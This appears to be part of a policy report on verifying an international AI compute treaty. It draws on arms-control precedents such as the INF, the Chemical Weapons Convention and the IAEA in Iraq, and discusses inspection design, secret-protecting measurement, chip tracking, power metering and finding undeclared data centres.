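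The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It has a stronger rule for such cases. If the agency can't get enough assurance about how a site uses its chips, the operator has to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means have to confirm that they stay off. This gives the operator a reason to cooperate, because delay costs it money. But a government that has expelled the inspectors may refuse to switch anything off, so the rule would work best when the operator's government wants to keep the treaty.

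### Handling an anomaly

The most serious dispute at Votkinsk was over the X-ray system. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it. Soviet officials objected on grounds of safety, operating procedures and storage of the tapes, and had not yet accepted the system as ready. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building on the American compound, under constant American watch, while their governments discussed the dispute.

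On 9 March the Soviet officials moved the railcar out without a scan, and two more followed. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked them to open the first container, which they did. The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both capitals sent experts to the factory. After five days of talks the two sides agreed on changes to the procedure, and the system was working by the end of March.

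The inspectors handled the refusal well. They had the right to open a container as a fallback, and they recorded the refusal without claiming that the missile was banned. But the dispute took about a month to settle, as long as the whole training run in the example. A compute treaty would need fallback checks that inspectors could use within hours.

Suppose 5% of the example site's chip-hours, or 0.84 million a week, are normally unexplained, and one week the figure rises to two million. The inspectors first check their own meters and ask the operator to explain. The operator might say that a new cooling problem slowed the chips, so the declared jobs took longer. The inspectors could check this against the temperature records and rerun a sample of the work. If the explanation fails, they open servers and look for unlisted cables.

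The deadline for each step should depend on the size of the gap. A gap of two million chip-hours a week would take almost nine weeks to add up to a quarter of a forbidden run, so the operator could reasonably be given several days to answer. A gap of 12 million a week would take ten days, so the inspectors would need an answer by the next day.

The parties also have to decide whether the suspect job must stop while the inspectors investigate. Operators regularly save the state of a training run, so they could resume it later, but at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping the whole site would cost $4.8 million a day. Stopping only the suspect job would be cheaper and usually enough. Someone would have to compensate an operator that turned out to be honest, or companies would oppose every investigation.

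### The report and the host's comments

INF inspectors had to write their report at the site within four hours of finishing an inspection. For the permanent monitoring in Votkinsk and Magna, the team leader delivered a report within three days of the end of each month. Reports had to be factual, and gave the number of items and the measurements, which an inspector and an escort had both signed at the time. Only the hosts could take photographs. They did so at the inspectors' request, with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.

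If something looked suspicious, the escort had to clarify it during the visit. If the escort could not resolve the question, it went into the report along with the explanations and photographs. The host could add written comments, and the team leader and an escort then signed two copies. Their signatures confirmed what both sides had seen without implying that they agreed on what it meant.

A data centre report could follow the same pattern, listing the servers opened, the seals checked, the unexplained chip-hours and the operator's explanation without saying whether anyone had broken the treaty. Inspectors can record a count in four hours but can't rerun a week of computation, so the technical results would have to follow in a second report. The parties should set dates for that report and the host's reply, or the host could delay both by asking for more time.

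Failure at this stage would be easy to see. The host might refuse to sign, or first comment on a measurement after its own escort had certified it. Requiring both sides to sign each measurement immediately makes a later denial less believable.

### Challenge inspections

These steps apply to a declared site. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections, in which a member that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on the other's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse the inspection, though it can negotiate over what the inspectors see.

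The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. It has 12 hours to do so and needs the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, so no single country can veto it.

The OPCW must give the host at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The host must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. The two sides can then argue about where the boundary lies for up to 72 hours. The host can therefore keep the inspectors out for up to 108 hours after they land, though the inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours.

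These limits suit a chemical plant, which is hard to clean completely in four and a half days. In the same time, a 100,000-chip site could do about 16% of a 10^26 FLOP training run, or delete the records of a whole one. A challenge inspection could still reveal an undeclared cluster after a delay, because the chips would still be there, but it would be much less reliable for finding out what the cluster had done. A compute treaty should allow less time for arguing about boundaries and require the host to preserve all logs from the moment of the request.

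No member is known to have used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the convention, but has not asked for a challenge inspection of either. A state that requests one may have to reveal how it learned of the suspected site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has moved the evidence, the accused state can claim they have cleared it. Members can also ask for clarification privately, with much less harm to diplomatic relations.

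Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the lack of inspection requests to the violator's powerful allies. Under the convention's voting rule, an ally can't block an inspection alone, so this explanation requires allies to put pressure on the accuser. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why nobody has challenged a country without such an ally. Members may have held back partly because they lacked good targets.

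### Should an anomaly trigger a visit automatically?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual compute readings should trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. They do not specify how to calibrate the triggers, though the proposal depends largely on that calibration.

Suppose the body checks the accounts of 40 large data centres every week, or 2,080 accounts a year. If 1% of honest accounts set off an alarm, the body would make about 21 unnecessary visits a year. If 5% did, it would make 104. If there were also one real breach a year and the system always caught it, about one visit in 22 would find a violation at the 1% rate, and one in 105 at the 5% rate.

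The body could staff these visits. If each takes ten inspectors five days, including travel, 104 visits a year need 5,200 inspector-days, or about 24 full-time staff. The expense would be far greater for operators if they had to stop work. At $4.8 million a day, halting the whole site for two days after each of the 104 alarms would cost them about $1 billion a year in total. Their governments would soon press for a less sensitive trigger, and inspectors might search less carefully after a hundred visits that found nothing.

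The body could reduce false alarms by waiting for a second bad week before sending a team. If errors in the two weeks were independent, a 1% false alarm rate would fall to 0.01%, or about one visit every five years. But a faulty meter would probably give a bad reading in both weeks, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting also uses up time, since two weeks is almost half of a 29-day run.

An automatic but limited first response would be better. An alarm would require the operator to answer within a day and allow inspectors already at the site to check the meters and open some servers. If the gap persisted or was very large, a full team would come unless three-quarters of the members of an executive council voted within 12 hours to stop it, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. No state would have to act as accuser, which is the main advantage of the Uppsala proposal.

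An operator that knows the trigger can try to stay just below it. If the alarm goes off at 5%, the operator could hide 4% of the site's chip-hours every week and complete a 10^26 run in about two years. The body should therefore have a second alarm for the total over many weeks. Both alarms work only where the body has installed meters, so member states would still need the right to request an inspection elsewhere.

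## How can inspectors check a data centre without carrying off its secrets?

States will accept the visits and meters described so far only if they believe that inspectors won't learn more than they need to. The same problem arose in talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to go and look, but each visit would also be a chance to spy. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, as Daley recounts.

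### What access gives away

Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state has to show its rival enough to prove that it complies, but the same access can expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. The trade-off is worst when states can't learn enough from outside and when permitted and forbidden work share a building. Both conditions apply to a large data centre, which contains several kinds of secret:

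- Model weights are the finished product. A rival that copied them would have the model without paying to train it.
- Training methods include the choice of data and the techniques for keeping thousands of chips busy. They would help a rival with every later model.
- Customers' data can include private conversations and company documents.
- Military and intelligence work may run on the same chips as commercial work.
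- Chip counts, spare capacity and breakdowns show how fast a state could mobilise its computing, and where the bottlenecks are.

Stopping inspectors from copying a model is easier than stopping them from taking other secrets, because a model is so much larger. Suppose a doctored meter secretly sent out 1,000 bits a second. The two terabytes of weights in the earlier example would take about 500 years to leak. A ten-page note on how the developer trained the model, about 30,000 characters long, would take four minutes. A rival could learn from a single bit whether a particular building is used for military work.

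### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley's main requirement is "filterability", which means that inspectors should be able to learn whether a site complies without learning anything else. The host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to trust their promise to ignore everything else.

For example, inspectors at the 100,000-chip site need to know whether unexplained chip-hours stayed below the limit each week. If their reports also listed the chip-hours of every job, a year of reports would show when the developer started each large run, how long it took and how often it failed. Daley adds that a rival could combine such figures with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, or store them until it had better tools to analyse them. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but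 concedes that nobody has shown a whole monitoring system could meet his requirement against a hostile state.

Without this separation, Daley expects a feedback loop. A host that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain that the host complies. Politicians and officials who dislike the treaty use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Better analysis doesn't solve this, because the software that finds a forbidden run can also extract more secrets from the same data. Daley thinks good design can slow the loop but not stop it.

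### Does the loop have to run away?

Daley's argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure how strong the loop is. Suppose each demand for access creates enough resistance and doubt to produce another demand *g* times as large. If the first demand has size 1, the total is:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g), for g below 1

If *g* is 0.5, the demands shrink and add up to twice the first one, and if it is 0.9, they add up to ten times the first. If *g* is 1 or more, their total grows without limit. Daley gives good reasons to think that *g* is above zero, but not that it reaches 1.

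The INF Treaty shows that the loop can stop. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk for another eleven years after the X-ray dispute there. The dispute did not turn into a demand to enter the factory, probably in part because the treaty had already settled what inspectors could ask for. In 1963, by contrast, the two sides were still negotiating how much access was enough.

Inspectors' access would be harder to settle in an AI treaty than in the INF Treaty, because members would have to revisit it as chips and training methods changed. But they could still agree in advance how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly. They could also favour methods that give more assurance without exposing more secrets.

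### Shielding, shared equipment and yes-or-no answers

Managed access is the oldest of these methods. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

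Much of this would work for counting chips. The host could cover labels and switch off screens while inspectors opened the 296 servers in their random sample. But inspectors can't find out what the chips are doing if the host has logged off the computers, so managed access is much better at protecting secrets about the building than about the work done there.

Measuring that work takes equipment, and each side has reason to distrust equipment the other supplies. A meter from the inspectors could contain a hidden transmitter, while one from the host could give false readings. The inspectors could bring several identical meters and let the host choose at random which to install and which to take apart. This works well for simple devices, but not for computer chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, notes that nuclear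 researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

Nuclear researchers have also built information barriers, which take a sensitive measurement and release only what both sides have agreed to share. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated one to a Russian delegation, using plutonium samples that included a part from a nuclear weapon. The system measured six properties, such as the plutonium's mass and age, and compared them with agreed limits. The Russians saw pass or fail lights but not the measurements.

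The demonstration showed that a device can give a useful answer about a secret object without revealing the details. But it did not show that the Russians could trust the answer, because the Americans had supplied both the device and the plutonium. No arms treaty has since adopted such a system for routine use. Cankaya mentions another information barrier, CIVET, which is meant to address the trust problem by running jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to inspect.

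A barrier for a data centre would also have to check that the host's records were genuine before it gave a result. A detector can measure plutonium's radiation directly, but much of the evidence about past computing is in records that the host could have altered.

The parties also have to agree on the questions in advance, since even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors can choose what to ask. Twenty questions of the form "does the model have more than X weights?" would be enough to pick out its size from about a million possible values.

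### Keeping the evidence on site

Inspectors can collect detailed evidence without taking it off the site. Training makes a site's power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this rhythm to detect training with a single meter for the whole site, taking at least two readings a second. But the rhythm also depends on the size of the model and the layout of the hardware, so the readings might tell a rival something about how the developer trains. A computer inside the site could analyse a week's readings, about 1.2 million numbers, and release only whether they show training.

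Limiting what inspectors store protects the host's secrets from later analysis with better tools. Inspectors need weekly totals to spot a small shortfall that continues for months, but they could delete the detailed readings once both sides had closed the week's account. They could not then reopen the account if they became suspicious later. It would be better for the host to keep the detailed file and the inspectors to keep only its hash. If a question came up, the host would have to produce a file that matched the hash.

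Inspectors also have to be vetted, because nobody can delete what an engineer remembers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject an individual inspector only before it receives notice of an inspection. Cankaya suggests that hosts could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other. This would make it harder for one government to use a whole team for spying, but it would also give more governments a possible source inside the site.

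### The MIRI design

Cankaya's working paper, published in June 2026, combines several of these protections in a system for two hostile states. It uses equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres, and no confidential data leave the site, even in encrypted form. A check would run as follows:

1. Small devices on the cluster's network cables calculate hashes of everything that goes in or out. They send only the hashes to the inspectors.
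2. The host keeps the data, along with a list of what its machines were doing.
3. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the host has to enter the matching data into a guarded computer room on the site.
4. The host, the inspectors and a third party each have their own computer in that room. The computers rerun the work and check it against the hashes and the host's list.
5. A result leaves the room only if all three computers agree. If they find no problem, it says little more than which samples they checked.

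This system does not need a chip that both sides trust. A splitter gives the host a copy of everything the inspectors' devices send, so the host can check the devices by calculating the same hashes itself and looking for anything extra. The splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a more detailed design for the network device. They calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a host that misreported one record in a thousand, however many records the site produces. Far fewer checks are needed if more of the records are false. For example, a 10^26 FLOP run would use 8% of the example site's chip-hours in a year. If hiding the run made 8% of the records false, 36 checks would have a 95% chance of finding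 at least one false record. Sampling also helps protect the host's secrets, because very little of its data enters the guarded room.

All of this depends on physical security. Cameras or guards have to watch who enters the data centre and which machines they touch. Sensors have to detect unexpected radio or sound signals, and inspectors have to check the cabling and a random selection of parts. Cankaya can tolerate a small hidden flow of data out of the main cluster, because it would be too slow for useful large-scale undeclared work. But a leak of even a few bits from the guarded room to the inspectors' side could do harm. The room might hold only three racks of servers, so it would be much easier to guard than the whole building.

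Cankaya relies on deterrence. Cheating isn't worthwhile for a treaty member that wants to stay undetected if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the gain from cheating.

### Objections to the design

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that both sides would also need a chip-tracking system they could trust. Otherwise a government and its companies could build a data centre without the inspectors knowing. The author agreed that this was very important but considered it outside the paper's scope, and more a political problem than a technical one. It is fair to leave that problem to others, but it means the design can only check declared sites.

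If a rerun doesn't match the record, the host may have lied or a computer may have made an error. Cankaya wants tests to establish how often such errors occur, and an agreed procedure for investigating the remaining mismatches. The inspectors' computer could also be programmed to fail as a way of leaking information, since even a missing result can convey one bit. The parties would therefore need to limit the number of failures they tolerate.

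A more serious problem for a compute treaty is that the design works better for running finished models than for training them. The traffic between a cluster and its customers is fairly small and shows what the model did. During training, there is far more traffic, and most of it passes between chips inside the cluster. Inspectors would need to put the whole training cluster behind one monitored boundary or sample the internal traffic, and engineers are still studying whether such sampling is possible at a realistic cost. Devices at the boundary are meant to stop the host from getting the results of a hidden job out, and Cankaya and colleagues accept that they don't directly prevent the job itself.

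The system has also not been built yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They describe the working paper as a draft and ask specialists to correct it. Basic questions remain open, such as how to install the devices securely.

### What works today

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness, from usable now to speculative. The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of the literature, not a survey of experts. The table combines these ratings with the newer work and adds what each method could expose.

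| Method | What it can show | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and opening servers | Whether the declared hardware is there | The site's layout and equipment | Usable now |
| Metering a site's power | How busy the site is, and perhaps whether it is training | When the developer starts and stops large runs | Usable now as a rough check; detection of training tested only in simulation |
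| Hashing network traffic and rerunning samples on site | Whether the records match the declared work | Very little, if the guarded room is secure | Some parts exist; no complete system |
| Counters and secure processors in the chips | How much work the chips did, and of what kind | Little, if both sides trust the chip | Needs years of research and replacement of chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a calculation is correct, without showing its inputs | Almost nothing | Works for small samples; far too slow for whole runs |

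A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cankaya cites a test in which one Nvidia A100 chip needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At 40% utilisation, the same chip could process the tokens in about 0.4 seconds, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long. At that ratio, proving every step of a 29-day training run would take the same number of chips about 150 years.

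Power metering has made more progress. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a site meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to judge readings over longer periods. Over a full day, the meter detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise the team found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, the disguise raised the compute needed by 93–267%. If the same were true at full scale, the 29-day run would take 56 to 106 days, which would give inspectors more time.

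These results are encouraging, but nobody has tested the method at a real data centre. It detects a regular rhythm, so other computing with a similar rhythm also triggers it. It shows that a site is training a model, but not how much compute the training has used.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took up that second question in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, with less encouraging results. Their measurements on A100 chips suggest that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden work a site could do. The limit became much tighter when the verifier could also rerun the declared work under known conditions. But rerunning it requires the developer's code and data, so this check needs a guarded room or something equivalent.

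A treaty that started now would therefore rely mostly on managed access, chip counts, power meters and people on site.

### A security office, an audit right and penalties

Inspectors have good reason to collect as much as they can, because they will get the blame for a missed violation. The body therefore needs a security office that does not report to the head of inspections. The office would test equipment for leaks, control what leaves a site and investigate complaints. It should also check what someone could learn by combining many harmless answers, as Daley recommends. It should be able to withhold data but not cancel visits, because hosts would press it to block inspections if it could.

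The host needs a right to audit the body. At the site, the host should receive a copy of everything the inspectors send out. Auditing headquarters is harder because the archive there also contains other countries' data and the inspectors' current suspicions. Outside auditors acceptable to both sides could search the archive for the host's data and report whether the body had deleted what it promised to. Such an audit would be pointless under the MIRI draft treaty, because the body would pass everything it collects to Washington and Beijing unfiltered.

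The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a model for penalties. The OPCW's director-general must discipline staff who break confidentiality, and can waive their immunity in serious cases so that national courts can try them. But the organisation isn't liable for leaks by its staff. A company that lost a valuable training method would want compensation, so an AI treaty should probably include a fund or insurance to provide it.

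Penalties alone won't deter a government that uses inspectors as spies. If a stolen training method is worth $1 billion and investigators have a 10% chance of tracing the leak, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to deter the theft. No individual could pay that, and a government might not agree to pay it. Suspending the offending state's right to send inspectors would be easier to enforce, but in a treaty between two powers it would also stop half the inspections.

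## How would the body find computing that nobody declared?

The checks described so far start from a list that the inspected state wrote. Inspectors who pick servers at random from that list will never pick one in an unlisted building, however often they visit. To find out whether the list is complete, they need evidence that does not come from the state, such as a factory's sales records, a satellite image or an employee's tip.

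### What Iraq taught the IAEA

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found all the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was working towards a bomb in other buildings on the same site, which routine inspections did not cover, and at secret plants elsewhere. One of its methods used giant electromagnets to enrich uranium. The United States had given up this method after the Second World War, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it.

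The programme was discovered after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to let inspectors go wherever they wanted. An Iraqi defector and American intelligence told them what to look for and where. In June 1991 a team near Fallujah photographed trucks driving off with the magnets while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

Until then the IAEA had mainly checked whether a state's declared material was all accounted for. It now also checks whether everything it knows about the state's nuclear work is consistent. In 1993 its governing board looked at American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites that North Korea had not declared. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports much more of its nuclear industry and admits inspectors to undeclared places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, and some states have never accepted it.

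### Comparing three streams of information

The IAEA calls this work state evaluation. As Krawec describes it, analysts review each country roughly once a year, comparing what the state reports, what inspectors measure, and all other information, including news, trade data and tips from other governments. These sources overlap on purpose, so a false entry in one is likely to contradict something in another.

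Suppose a state declares 400,000 AI chips, but the manufacturers' records show sales of 430,000, and a building permit lists a 45-megawatt power connection for a new warehouse. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, so the missing 30,000 would need about 39 megawatts. The chips may be spares and the warehouse may be for frozen food, but together the two facts are a good reason to ask the state about the warehouse, and to send inspectors if the answer is weak.

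The IAEA has software that adds new items from the news and other public sources to a database twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Each analyst covers a group of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. Krawec rated a version of this database for AI more feasible than voluntary reporting or compulsory hardware inventories.

Her ratings are one researcher's judgements about how easy each tool would be to start, and they do not measure how well it would expose a cheat. A government that hid a cluster would try to keep it out of the news, so the database would probably catch careless companies sooner than determined states.

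### Following chips from the factory

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into keeping monitored sites within the rules, tracking new chips into those sites, and finding chips that are already outside. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds fall. New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest patterns. If tracking new chips worked perfectly, the body would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began.

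That search would be large. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size would still be worrying, because a million H100s working together at 40% utilisation would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about three days. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which deliberately lists only large sites, covers only about 15% of the chips.

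Random sampling could do better if the body had every chip's serial number. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips all the way from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would draw serial numbers from the manufacturer's records, so the sample could include chips that owners had hidden, and ask the owners to produce those chips. As with altered servers, if 1% of all chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 5,000 chips were missing out of 20 million, inspectors would need a sample of about 12,000 for the same chance.

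Tracking chips through a register works only if their serial numbers are hard to fake and the register is complete. Chips sold before the treaty would be the main difficulty, although Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many of them afterwards.

Sales records can also name the wrong buyer. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The width of that range gives an idea of how much trade records miss.

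Customs and financial records can help the body find undeclared computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests looking for countries that import far more chips than their declared sites need, and having banks flag unusual purchases. Buyers can try to avoid these checks by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests other signs, such as split orders, new leases and job advertisements for data centre staff. All of these methods work better against companies than governments. At $30,000 per H100, the price Baker and colleagues use, 10,000 chips cost $300 million. A company would find it hard to hide that purchase from its bank, but a large country could hide it in its defence budget.

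### Location, user and use

Export officials already try to find out where chips end up. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They cover three questions:

- **Where is the chip?** Officials can visit, which is reliable but expensive, or ask for a live video tour, which a smuggler could fake with AI. They can also measure how quickly the chip answers a signal.
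- **Who has it?** Exporters can search company records for hidden owners before a sale. This does not reveal what happens to the chip later.
- **What is it for?** Exporters can compare the buyer's stated purpose with its known business. A property company that orders 5,000 chips for medical research should expect questions.

The signal check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres and the chip is within 600 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia but not in China. A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software version would cost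 less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends combining these signals with physical inspections to follow up leads. It predicts that they will make smuggling more expensive, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to their shortcomings.

Export officials want to know whether a chip has left the permitted country, but a state that cheats on a compute treaty can hide chips within its own borders. A reply within one millisecond narrows a chip's location to a circle 150 kilometres in radius, which could contain both a declared data centre and a secret one. The state could also disconnect the chips, and inspectors would then know that certain chips had stopped replying but not where to look for them. Chips made in China for Chinese buyers would not be in an American system.

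### American rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces American export controls. In January 2026 it began deciding case by case whether to license sales of certain chips to China, instead of presuming that it would refuse (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

In November BIS extended its controls to computing that customers rent. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count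 as one. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, although companies based in the United States can send monthly reports instead.

The limit is low compared with a treaty threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach that threshold, but 39 days to do 10^24 FLOP. Counting linked sites together is a useful precedent for a treaty because it stops a customer from staying under the limit by renting small amounts of compute in several buildings.

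The rule also requires a supplier to presume that the use is forbidden if a data centre won't say who its customers are. But the law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover computing services, and had supported a bill that would have given it the power to regulate them. The rule may therefore face a legal challenge.

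Mandatory chip tracking was close to becoming law in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The act would make the Commerce Department require a location or inventory check for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia had also announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the March version of the bill allowed "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. The objection is fair, because an owner who knows the inspection date can borrow chips for the day.

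Avellar points out that these rules let American officials test methods that a treaty could use later. The records would be less useful to an international body if they came only from Washington, because China could not check them. Manufacturers would also need to report directly to the body.

### Buildings, heat and power

A large cluster is hard to hide from above because of its cooling equipment. Epoch's researchers estimate a data centre's power use by counting the fans on its cooling units, as they explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. TechSpot reports that the estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn.

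Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size with the time H100s would need at 40% utilisation.

| Chips at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | A very large cooling plant | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 290 days | 3 days |
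| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 7.9 years | 29 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with 10,000 or more chips if nobody is hiding them. Their conclusion rests on one test of image-recognition software, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret cluster of even 100,000 chips, though it would be hard to hide. The owner could, for example, put it underground and release the heat into a lake.

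Under a 10^26 threshold, a single site too small for satellites to find reliably would need most of a year or longer to exceed it. A group of small sites is the greater danger. Scher and Thiergart's benchmark of 5,000 chips is below the size that satellites find reliably, and twenty sites of that size could share a 10^26 run. Under a 10^24 threshold, satellites would be of little use.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres use a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could check those above 10 megawatts one by one. At 0.1 megawatts, they would also have to consider millions of ordinary commercial customers. If their software wrongly flagged 1% of a million customers, they would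 have 10,000 buildings to visit.

A state can also avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, more than the 130 megawatts that 100,000 H100s need. Power records are therefore most useful for checking a building that analysts already suspect.

### People who know

Even a well-hidden cluster needs people to build it, run it and use it, and any of them could report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many construction and maintenance workers. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. But a government could use 30 carefully chosen people and watch them closely. If each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one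 report that year would be only 3%. The group could shrink further as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

Some governments pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Three people whose information led to a $415 million settlement with the bank Merrill Lynch in 2016 received $83 million. This shows that money can persuade insiders to report a company in a country whose courts will protect them. But an engineer who reports a secret military project risks prison, and the engineer's family may too.

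Baker and colleagues would have inspectors meet employees in person at regular intervals, so that a meeting would not mark anyone out as an informer. Employees could also see, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared, so that they could report anything false. Inspectors would ask only a narrow set of agreed questions, to protect trade secrets. But staff at a hidden site would not be on the interview list, so the body should also talk to suppliers, builders and people who have left the declared laboratories.

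Nobody has measured how often such a programme would succeed, but it needs no new technology and could start soon after a treaty was signed.

### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

Member states can use spies, intercepted messages and hacking to look for hidden sites, and pass leads to the body. The IAEA has often learned of violations this way, according to Baker and colleagues. But an inspectorate that relies on intelligence agencies can end up working for them, as happened in Iraq.

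The UN Security Council created the Special Commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, and governments lent it most of its inspectors. The United States provided a U-2 spy plane to photograph sites that UNSCOM chose.

Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. In 1995 governments helped UNSCOM establish from suppliers' sales records that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. About 17 tonnes were missing. In July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. The next month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, which helped force Iraq to admit that it had put the agents into weapons.

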